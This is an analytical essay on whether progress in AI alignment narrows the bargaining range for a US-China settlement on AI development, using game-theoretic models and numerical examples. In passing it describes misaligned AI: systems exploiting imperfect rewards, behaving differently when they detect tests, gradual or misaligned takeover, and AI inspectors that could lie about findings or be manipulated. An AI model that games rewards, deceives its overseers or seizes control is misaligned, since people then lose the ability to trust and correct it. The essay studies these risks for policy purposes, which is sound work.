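# Does progress on AI alignment weaken the incentive to settle instead of race?

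## What rivals would settle, and what happens if they do not

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power between states roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it, and each has reasons to want to be first. Many of the people involved also worry that they could build it and fail to control it. Rivals have this worry in common, and many proposals for AI agreements depend on it. But the worry may fade if researchers get better at making AI do what its developers intend.

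*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, the United States is the leader, the party more likely to win a race, and China is the laggard, the party less likely to win. Both fear losing control of the AI they build. If they race, one of them may become dominant, or an AI that neither controls may ruin both. If they make a deal, the leader gives up some of its advantage and the laggard gives up its chance of overtaking. If a laboratory then published a method that halved the danger of losing control, the laggard would have as much reason as before to fear losing to its rival. But racing would look like a better bet to the leader, which might no longer want the deal.

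### The danger they share

Misalignment risk is the chance that an advanced AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this could happen. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, but the reward only approximates what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even when a system behaves well, its developers cannot infer its goal from its behaviour, because many different goals could have produced the same behaviour. The behaviour may also change once the system leaves the training environment, and some current systems can tell when they are being tested. A misaligned AI could do enormous harm without being hostile, simply by using up resources that people need.

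Nobody knows how large the risk is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% (the figure varies within the survey) saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster on this scale. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero. Alignment progress means research that lowers misalignment risk, or that lowers the time and performance developers give up to reduce that risk. Research can do one without the other. For instance, a faster safety test may leave a careless project just as dangerous as before.

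### Who would bargain, and over what

Governments are the obvious parties to a settlement, since they command armies and control the export of chips. Firms matter too, because they own the models and can often speed up or slow down without anyone's permission. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and companies would join partly to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. Groups divided more by values than by nationality could also bargain, such as religious communities or political movements with opposed ideas of what people should do with a vastly richer world. These groups rarely take part in summits, but they have a stake in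 who holds power afterwards.

A settlement is an agreement among rivals on how fast to develop AI, how to share its benefits, or how to divide power afterwards. Speed has had the most detailed treatment. Finke starts from an agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. The cap would slow development without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it. The signatories would raise the cap when agreed conditions held, and progress in alignment is one candidate condition. Finke would also let a signatory withdraw on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A well-chosen cap would result in pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety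 work can keep up with.

Terms on benefits could guarantee the laggard a share of the income or access to the leader's models. Terms on power could promise each government its territory and political system no matter who builds the decisive AI, or set aside part of future resources for groups that would otherwise get nothing. Rendall and colleagues list further proposals, including a worldwide moratorium, an international regulator, and a single international project modeled on the early plans for atomic energy. They see obstacles to all of these, but think joint safety research might succeed even if the rest fail.

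What a party will accept depends on what it expects if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Here, that is an unrestrained race. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, so the race itself adds to the danger. But Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the main threat to stability is a long, murky period before AI reaches human level, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. A government that agreed with her would find an unrestrained race easier to accept, and would ask for more in return for giving it up.

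### An orchard in dispute

Such bargains are easier to understand through an example without AI. A sister and a brother both claim an orchard worth 100. If they go to court, the sister has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each will pay 10 in legal fees. On average, the lawsuit is worth 50 to her (60 less the fee) and 30 to him (40 less the fee). She should therefore accept any settlement that gives her more than 50, and he should accept any that leaves him more than 30, so her share can go up to 70. Shares for her between 50 and 70 make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to the no-agreement outcome. The range is 20 wide because a settlement saves both legal fees.

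Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied this reasoning to states. War is costly and risky, so under very broad conditions there is some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, even when one of them expects to win. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and can gain by bluffing about them. The second is that both sides can see a good bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it.

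A disaster could also hit both siblings. Nobody tends the trees while the case drags on, and there is a 20% chance that blight kills all of them. This risk lowers the value of the lawsuit to 38 for the sister and 22 for the brother. She would now settle for anything above 38, and he would let her have anything up to 78, so the bargaining range has doubled to 40. It has grown only because the trees may die during the lawsuit, which leaves each sibling with less to gain from refusing to settle.

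Suppose the prize of the AI race is worth 1, the leader wins it with probability *p*, racing reduces each side's payoff by *c*, and *r* is the chance that a misaligned AI destroys the prize for everyone. Without an agreement, the leader expects (1 − *r*)*p* − *c* and the laggard expects (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) − *c*, for a total of 1 − *r* − 2*c*. A safe settlement would give them the whole 1 to divide, so the bargaining range is *r* + 2*c* wide. The range grows one for one with *r*, and faster if the catastrophe would also cause losses outside the prize, such as the deaths of both populations. As *r* rises, the leader's expected payoff falls further than the laggard's because the leader expected to get more of the prize.

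This calculation assumes that the settlement removes the danger. If some risk *q* remains under the agreement, the range is only *r* − *q* + 2*c* wide. If two powers agreed to split the profits of AI but kept building as fast as before, *q* would be close to *r*, and the shared danger would add almost nothing to their incentive to settle. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a much stronger motive for agreements that slow or change development than for agreements that only divide the proceeds.

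The catastrophe also has to be shared. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. But one state's defeat is its rival's gain, so a state that fears defeat more than loss of control may want to race faster.

### A deal both prefer, and restraint without one

A wide bargaining range means that a deal would suit every party, but not that each party would hold back without one. People arguing about AI races often confuse these two claims.

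An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about each other's company. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would want to leave alone. In other situations the only equilibrium is an outcome that everybody dislikes.

Roussel and colleagues model the AI race as two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. Suppose that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and even a small edge in capability matters a great deal. Both states then prefer a joint pause to a joint race, however mild the catastrophe, because each has the same chance of winning either way and the pause removes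 the risk. But in this model a state will still race while its rival pauses, unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if it puts that multiple at nearly 9 or more.

Between those two thresholds, the states could settle into either both pausing or both racing, since each is an equilibrium, and which one they reach depends on trust. Below 1.6, racing is the only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if both stopped. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that real AI development is in this position, and that coordinated restraint would be better for everyone, including the likely winners. It attributes this partly to decision-makers seeing falling behind as certain and immediate, but catastrophe as only a future possibility. Roussel and colleagues think the outcome depends on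 how much harm governments believe a loss of control would do, and they read the spread of public warnings and safety institutes since 2023 as a sign that governments' estimates of that harm are rising.

The exact multiples deserve little weight because the preprint has not been peer-reviewed and each state in its model chooses only once, with no option between racing and pausing. The gap between the thresholds matters more. It takes far more fear for a state to hold back alone than to keep a promise that the other side is also keeping.

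The leader is usually harder to satisfy in a negotiation, because it expects more from a race. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader will pause at a lower level of fear than the laggard, and this difference in thresholds grows with the lead. For some parameter values, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

A formal settlement is supposed to let the parties rely on each other to keep a deal they prefer, through inspections, penalties or the threat of a damaged reputation, but it will not always succeed. Fearon's problem of trust is worst for promises about how power will be divided after the race, since a winner strong enough to dominate its rival may no longer need to keep them.

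### The rivalry in late 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed on peripheral issues but not on how fast to develop AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments have also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

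The competition continues regardless. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese users rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

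It is unclear whether both sides are racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they trace the story of a race mainly to American sources. They add that China may feel compelled to race if that story takes hold. If they are right, the outcome without an agreement is for now milder than an all-out race, but it could get worse.

There are three main views of how alignment progress affects rivals in this position. The first is that safer AI weakens the motive to settle, because the likely winner loses less by refusing. The second is that alignment progress makes settlement easier, because rivals then give up less speed to be safe, and trustworthy AI could help monitor and enforce the terms. The third is that danger was never enough to stop a race, so reducing it prevents little cooperation.

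## The case that safer AI weakens the motive to settle

No published work seems to set out from start to finish the argument that safer AI weakens the motive to settle, but several contain parts of it. In full, it has seven steps:

1. A misaligned AI would ruin the winner of the race along with the loser.
2. That is more likely to happen in a race than under a settlement that slows development.
3. Each party will accept a settlement only if it expects at least as much from settling as from racing.
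4. Alignment progress lowers the danger of a race by more than it lowers the danger under a settlement.
5. Racing therefore becomes more attractive compared with settling, and the leader's expectations rise the most because it is likelier to win.
6. Both parties hold out for more, and the bargaining range narrows.
7. Deals fail more often when the range is narrow, so alignment progress makes a settlement less likely.

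*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes writers who wanted regulation to slow AI down so that there would be time to make intelligent machines safe. If that is the purpose, there is less reason to slow down once safety comes easily. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared AI with nuclear weapons and concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI. Other countries can usually live with one more nuclear power, because deterrence has been stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. An AI that could rapidly improve itself would expose every state to an accident that might kill everyone, or to domination by whoever built it. Even a lead of a few months might be enough for domination, because AI would speed up research so much that rivals would fall many technological generations behind. Alignment progress would reduce the danger of an accident,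 and with it part of what states gain from a treaty, but it would not reduce the fear of domination. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that a ban on AI would require strong evidence of very high risks in the near term, and safer AI would make such evidence harder to find.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) looks at companies instead of states. It lists five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety: trust, a large shared benefit from cooperating, little to lose if a rival breaks its word, little to gain from breaking one's own, and "Shared Downside", meaning that everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates. Alignment progress weakens the last condition, but the other four could still support a deal.

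The model by Roussel and colleagues can quantify this effect. Its threshold of 1.6 for keeping to a joint pause assumed that racing carried a 15% risk. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.2 when the risk is 40% and 2.2 when it is 10%. A state that thought a catastrophe exactly as bad as victory is good would therefore keep to a joint pause at 40% risk and break it at 10%. If anything, these figures understate the effect, because in the model a racer who runs less risk also gains less speed. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh likewise find that low risk leads to racing.

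### A bargain in numbers

Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe leaves both sides with nothing. Both sides value resources linearly, so twice as much is worth twice as much to them. A settlement still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, because slower development is not perfectly safe. Racing has no downside apart from the risk of catastrophe.

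If racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, the leader expects 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the prize from a race. Under a settlement it keeps its share only if there is no catastrophe, so a share *s* is worth 0.95*s*, and the leader needs at least 0.42 ÷ 0.95, or 44% of the resources, to settle. The laggard expects 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from a race and needs 19%. Together they need 63%, which leaves 37% to bargain over. If alignment progress cuts the race risk to 10% but leaves the settlement's risk unchanged, the leader needs 66% and the laggard 28%, which leaves only about 5% to bargain over.

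| | Race risk 40% | Race risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Least the leader will accept | 44% | 66% |
| Least the laggard will accept | 19% | 28% |
| Bargaining range | 37% | 5% |
| Leader's share if they split the range equally | 63% | 69% |
| Laggard's share if they split the range equally | 37% | 31% |

Both demands go up by half, so the laggard becomes harder to satisfy too. But the leader was asking for more to begin with, and its demand takes up most of the range that disappears. The laggard also ends up with less. It would get 37% from an equal split when racing is dangerous and only 31% when racing is safer. If racing were no more dangerous than settling, it would get 30%, the same as its chance of winning. If racing meant certain ruin, it would get half. So the laggard has two reasons to regret the progress: a deal is less likely, and a deal would give it less. (Splitting the range equally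 is a convention of bargaining theory, and a more patient leader might hold out for most of it.)

The general rule is simple. Let *p* be the leader's chance of winning, *r* the race risk and *q* the risk under a settlement. The leader needs a share of *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), and the laggard needs (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*). Added together these come to (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), so the part left to bargain over is

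(*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

The size of the surplus depends on the gap between the danger of racing and the danger of settling. The leader's chance of winning affects who gets more, but not the size of the surplus. If racing carried a 40% risk and settling a 35% risk, only 8% would be left to bargain over.

The fourth step, that progress helps racers more than it helps parties to a settlement, therefore needs the closest examination. Some research probably helps parties to a settlement more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that much safety research develops ways to discover that a system is dangerous, such as tests for deception or hidden goals. A developer benefits from a bad result only if it can then stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't. Better tests should therefore reduce risk more under a settlement than in a race. If they cut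 the settlement risk from 35% to 5% while the race risk stayed at 40%, the bargaining range would grow from 8% to 37%. A training method that kept AI obedient however fast its developers worked would have the opposite effect, since racers could use it as easily as anyone.

The first kind of progress can help only so much, because under these assumptions the bargaining range can never be wider than the race risk. If racing carried a 10% risk, even a perfectly safe settlement would leave only 10% to bargain over. Once racing is safe enough, the range has to be narrow, however safe research has made the settlement.

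Two perfectly informed parties could agree on a division within a range of 5%, but real parties make mistakes. Suppose the leader thinks its chance of winning is 80%, while the laggard still puts its own chance at 30%. At a 10% race risk, their demands now add up to 104% of the resources, so no deal is possible. At a 40% race risk, the same disagreement leaves about 30% to bargain over. If inspections used up a twentieth of the prize, they would also eliminate most of the narrow range but only a small part of the wide one. The seventh step therefore looks sound, because a more dangerous race leaves a range wide enough for a deal even when the parties misjudge their chances.

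### If more resources matter less and less

The example assumed that each extra share of the resources is worth as much as the last. That assumption fits a movement that wants to spread its values as widely as possible, but it fits less well for a government that mostly wants to be safe and prosperous, because the first tenth of a vastly richer world might give that government nearly everything it wants.

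One common way to represent such preferences is to take the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the resources is worth half as much as all of them. If racing and settling are equally dangerous, the danger cancels out of the comparison. Racing gives the leader a 70% chance of everything, which is worth 0.7. A certain share of 49% is worth the same, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. By the same reasoning, the laggard, with a 30% chance of winning, will accept 9%. That leaves 42% of the resources to bargain over even with no difference in danger, because both parties will accept less than their expected share from racing to avoid the gamble.

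Alignment progress still narrows the range for them. With a 5% settlement risk, the range shrinks from 77% to 48% as the risk from racing falls from 40% to 10%. That loss is almost as large as in the linear case, but the remaining range leaves room for plenty of error and expense.

A ruler who wants supremacy might instead think half the resources worth only a quarter as much as all of them. If both parties felt this way and racing were no more dangerous than settling, the leader would insist on 84% of the resources and the laggard on 55%, which total more than 100%. With a 5% settlement risk, no deal would suit both of them until the race risk passed 50%. Cutting the race risk from 40% to 10% would therefore destroy no deal, because none was available at 40%.

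So the argument is strongest for rivals whose values are close to linear. How much it matters between the United States and China depends on whether their leaders want security or supremacy. It also depends on whether the country behind can trust the country ahead to let it keep a small share, since a guaranteed 9% is worth little if a dominant rival can take it back.

### What the published cases for cooperation depend on

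Two of the most detailed published arguments for cooperation become weaker if we assume alignment is solved, but a fair amount of their reasoning still applies. This suggests that fear of misalignment isn't the only reason to keep a deal.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. An advantage that large requires AI to improve very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up or interfere in time. But sudden improvement leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be terrible. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue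 that the conditions people cite as reasons to race would make it both more likely and worse.

They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

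That tolerance depends on racing being a disaster. Suppose safer AI raised the value of racing alone to 9 and of a joint race to 5. A state would then need to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state would race regardless of what it expected the rival to do. So alignment progress can undermine a deal that both sides would still much prefer to a race, because each needs stronger proof that the other is keeping to it.

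In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. Only a chance of losing control above 20% would have stopped it, and any alignment progress therefore makes the decision to build easier.

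Katzke and Futerman have two further reasons for restraint, and neither requires the AI to be misaligned. One is that the race could start a war. A country that expected a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small. Without good security, spies could steal the model and the lead would be worth little, but good security would give the country that is behind more reason to attack. The other reason is that the few people in control of a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

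Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They list five ways in which developing it could lead to catastrophe. Takeover by a misaligned AGI is one, and the other four could happen with an AGI that did exactly as it was told:

- **Misuse.** A group that controlled an obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else.
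- **Preventive war.** States might attack a rival to keep it from getting AGI first.
- **Accumulated disruption.** One shock after another could weaken institutions until society broke down and could not recover.
- **Gradual takeover.** Competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until nobody was in a position to take them back.

They also argue that a race would make nuclear deterrence less stable. AI might locate hidden submarines and missiles, autonomous weapons might knock out command systems, and officials would have less time to decide whether an attack was real. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear power that was falling further behind might hand launch decisions to a machine.

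Their remaining reason is that the prize may be smaller than racers think. The most advanced AI might dominate countries with today's systems but not a rival that is one step behind, and a rival can stay close by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. This turns out to matter a great deal in the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to summarise their case. They begin with a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does:

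| | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Joint race | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting what cooperation can add | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the dangers lowers the value of a joint race, but a state whose rival holds back still does better by racing than by holding back too (4 against 3). That changes only when racing alone is worth less because a decisive advantage is doubtful. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and one could object that a state racing alone faces many of the same dangers, which the second row leaves out. Alignment progress would remove only part of the doubt about a decisive advantage. It would make the leader less likely to lose control of its own AI, but would not reduce the risk of theft or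 sabotage.

These other reasons would widen the bargaining range. In the linear example, if a race also carried a 10% risk of a war that destroys the prize, and a settlement avoided that risk, the range at a 10% misalignment risk would be 15% instead of 5%. If researchers solved alignment completely, so that neither racing nor settling carried any misalignment risk, the danger of war alone would leave a range of 10%.

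The prospect of war widens the range of settlements both governments would accept, because both would count war as a loss. They might not count concentrated power as a loss. A president who expects to control the most powerful AI may see that control as a reason to build it, even if it is a catastrophe for the citizens. The danger of a coup should make voters and legislators want a settlement, but it widens the range only to the extent that they influence their government's decision.

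Some of these dangers might grow as alignment improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that learning a misaligned takeover was unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. Something similar seems true of preventive war. A laggard that expects the leader to lose control of its AI can discuss that shared problem with the leader, but it has a stronger reason to attack before the project is finished if it expects the leader to succeed. Alignment progress would then replace part of the shared danger with another one, and the range would shrink by less than in the first calculation.

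### Why this is not a case against alignment research

The same example shows why it would be unwise to conclude from this that alignment research does harm, or that people who want a settlement should hope AI stays frightening.

With linear values, the expected total for both parties together is simply the chance of avoiding catastrophe. That is 0.95 with a deal, 0.90 in a race with a 10% risk, and 0.60 in a race with a 40% risk. Compared with the safer race, the dangerous world is better by only 0.05 if it produces a deal, and worse by 0.30 if it does not. Assume, generously to the bet, that there is never a deal when the risk is low. If *d* is the chance of a deal when the risk is high, keeping the danger high pays only when

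0.95*d* + 0.60(1 − *d*) > 0.90.

So *d* has to be more than 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. If the safer world also had an even chance of a deal, *d* would have to be more than 93%. The 86% threshold falls to 67% if racing was less dangerous to begin with and the choice is between race risks of 20% and 10%. Nothing in the talks between the United States and China so far suggests that an agreement on the speed of development is this likely.

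But the total leaves out how the value is divided. The leader expects 0.63 from the safer race. In the dangerous world it expects only about 0.60 even if a deal is certain, so it prefers the safer world however likely a deal is. For the same reason, it may want to put off signing while it expects alignment to improve. The laggard expects 0.27 from the safer race, 0.18 from the dangerous one, and about 0.36 from a deal made under danger. It is better off in the dangerous world if the chance of a deal there is above 51%. A laggard could therefore have a selfish reason to want alignment research to go slowly, even when a deal is unlikely enough that slow progress would leave the two parties together much worse off on average.

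An outsider might also care about the division for its own sake. If we measure each party's value by the square root of its share, a world split 63 to 37 is worth about 1.4 times as much as one where the winner has everything. The break-even chance of a deal then falls from 86% to about 41%. But if the parties share these preferences, they have a wide bargaining range even when the risk is low, so it is hard to keep assuming that the safer world never produces a deal. If it produces a deal half the time, the break-even chance rises to about 70%.

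These calculations leave out countries that are not part of the talks. The forum post *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* compares unaligned AI to the alien threat that Ronald Reagan, speaking to the United Nations in 1987, imagined uniting the world. It warns that strong nations that badly need each other's cooperation may trample weaker ones further. A deal between two frightened powers could be worth 0.95 to them and nothing to everyone else.

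## The case that alignment progress makes settlement easier

The argument that safer AI weakens the motive to settle depends on alignment progress making a race safer by more than it makes a settlement safer. Much alignment research could instead improve the safety of a settlement more than that of a race. It could also make an agreement easier to keep and give the leading side something to offer the side that is behind. Trustworthy AI might one day help enforce the terms.

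### Methods that take time

A safety method is little use to a developer that has no time to apply it. Suppose finding hidden goals in a new system takes a year. Two powers that have agreed to slow down can take that long. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months may do a few weeks of the work and release the system anyway.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which each state can, in each period, deploy a risky technology, wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a weaker version that it already understands well. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win the race. They quote Geist and Lohn, who expect the greatest danger just after AI makes something newly possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. A settlement would let both sides wait out that early stage.

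A simple calculation shows how much the waiting could be worth. Suppose a system carries a 40% risk of catastrophe before any safety work, and each month of work removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk remains. Racers can spare one month, while parties to a settlement can spare twelve. With linear values, as before, the bargaining range depends on the method as follows:

| Remaining risk removed each month | Race risk | Settlement risk | Bargaining range |
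|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 31% | 11% |
| 17% | 33% | 4% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | almost 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 4% | almost 0% | 4% |

With a poor alignment method, an extra eleven months of safety work achieve little. A better method makes those months valuable but leaves the race dangerous, so the range of deals both sides would accept nearly triples. The best methods work so quickly that even racers benefit, and the range shrinks again. Alignment progress can therefore strengthen the incentive to settle for a while and then weaken it. The incentive starts to weaken sooner if the leader is far enough ahead to spend several months on safety without a deal.

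### Cheaper compliance

Besides taking time, safeguards may make a system slower, more expensive or less capable than a rival without them, a loss that researchers often call the safety tax. Parties to a settlement have to accept this loss, which leaves them less to divide.

With a race risk of 10% and a settlement risk of 5%, the range was about 5% when safeguards used up none of the prize's value. If safeguards use up 4% of that value, the range is only 1.3%. If research then reduces that share to 1%, the range recovers to 4.3%. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it could determine whether a narrow range survives the parties' mistakes.

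If alignment progress lets a party use safeguards while giving up little, the party also gains little by secretly removing them, so it is less tempted to cheat. Askell and colleagues list a low gain from cheating as one condition for cooperation, and alignment progress would strengthen it even as it weakened another, the fear of a shared disaster.

Alignment progress helps settlement most if the agreement is about safeguards. If the agreement limits the pace of development, a party can still gain a lead by breaking it, however easy the safeguards are to adopt. But faster safety work shortens the delay that the parties have to accept under such an agreement, and there is a formal result that faster safety work favours pacing over racing.

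### Discoveries in exchange for restraint

A leader can also offer the laggard some of what it has learned. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states make discoveries in AI until one discovery proves transformative. Neither state knows in advance which discovery that will be. In each period, a state chooses whether to do research, which costs money, may yield a discovery, and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it benefits and the other suffers a loss in every later period.

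Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing, although a laggard that falls too far behind may drop out. The leader benefits because it is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

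Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead may see no need to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard races, and with a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing.

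High stakes can help the pact. In that example, a state's loss per period from coming second is four times the cost of research. If the loss only equals the cost of research, the leader will not share at any gap, because it has too little to lose from a race. Large profits from ordinary AI make a pact harder. When each discovery is very valuable in itself, both states want to do their own research and keep the results, so no gap is suitable for a pact.

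Stafford and Trager also consider whether the leader could simply pay the laggard to stay out. Sometimes it could, and in some cases only payment works. But a paid laggard falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresees this will start racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that in turn, and this reasoning can work backward until the deal fails at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

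The pact can survive even when one side cannot watch the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still choose not to, because the research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule instead. In both cases, the pact is more likely to hold when any single discovery is unlikely to be the transformative one. It therefore suits a period when transformative AI is still many discoveries away, and it will be harder to arrange if both states think they are close to it.

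The historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states refused to accept permanent inferiority without something in return. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised civilian nuclear cooperation. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about forty could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the offer of civilian help for this, but they acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was such a trade. They also acknowledge that some studies found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

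Alignment methods seem ideal for such a trade, since the leader also becomes safer when the laggard uses them. Stafford and Trager count safe ways of operating a technology as knowledge a leader can share, but they do not model spending on safety. In their results, though, a leader too far ahead to fear being overtaken may share only to prevent accidents in the laggard's research. If alignment progress makes those accidents rare, the leader has less reason to share, even though it has more to offer. The laggard also has less to fear from doing research in secret.

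Sharing can also close the gap between rivals, which can raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a moderately hostile laggard deploys a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up raises the risk. A very hostile laggard that is only slightly behind will cut corners to win, and helping it catch up lowers the risk.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

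States have sometimes shared safety technology without asking for anything in return. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear warhead without a secret code. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing alignment methods, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They add that sharing would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt a solution once one state had found it.

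They describe a transfer of information about the technology but give no details of what the United States held back. This information was relatively safe to share because someone can explain how a lock works without revealing the codes or helping anyone build a better bomb.

Alignment methods are harder to separate from the power of the system they protect. Developers make models more reliable with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post on how people respond to safety improvements, mentions the possibility that this training also enabled more advanced models. A government might hesitate to give a rival such a method, even if it would reduce the chance of an accident.

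The precedent is also stronger evidence for sharing than for settlement, because it suggests that two rivals can make each other's weapons safer while they continue to build more of them. Stafford and Trager recount that both superpowers kept deploying more warheads on intercontinental missiles for most of the Cold War, and that the numbers began to fall only in the late 1980s.

### AI that helps to keep agreements

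Advanced AI might help with both of Fearon's obstacles to a bargain, hidden information and mistrust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could provide information and monitor arms control agreements, and might enable countries to make binding commitments. It might also be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that lead them to misread a rival.

Suppose two governments agree to limit the training of new models. A human inspector at a data centre could see valuable secrets, so the host would want to keep the inspector out. An AI inspector could in principle examine everything, report only whether the host had kept to the limit, and then delete what it had seen. A similar system might release payments or share technology automatically when both sides met the agreed conditions. These uses depend on alignment, because an inspector with goals of its own could lie about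 what it found.

This could offset some of the damage alignment progress does to trust. In the example based on Katzke and Futerman, when racing became more attractive, the confidence a state needed in its rival's restraint rose from 11% to 83%. Very good automated inspections might provide that much confidence where ordinary ones might not.

An AI inspector can be perfectly aligned with the wrong party. If the leader builds it, the laggard has to worry that it will serve the leader, and a stronger alignment method makes that worry worse. Both sides would need a way to check whose instructions the system follows. Rendall and colleagues expect states to want AI that serves their own interests. They also cite evidence that skilled adversaries can manipulate frontier systems, which would give the inspected party an obvious way to cheat.

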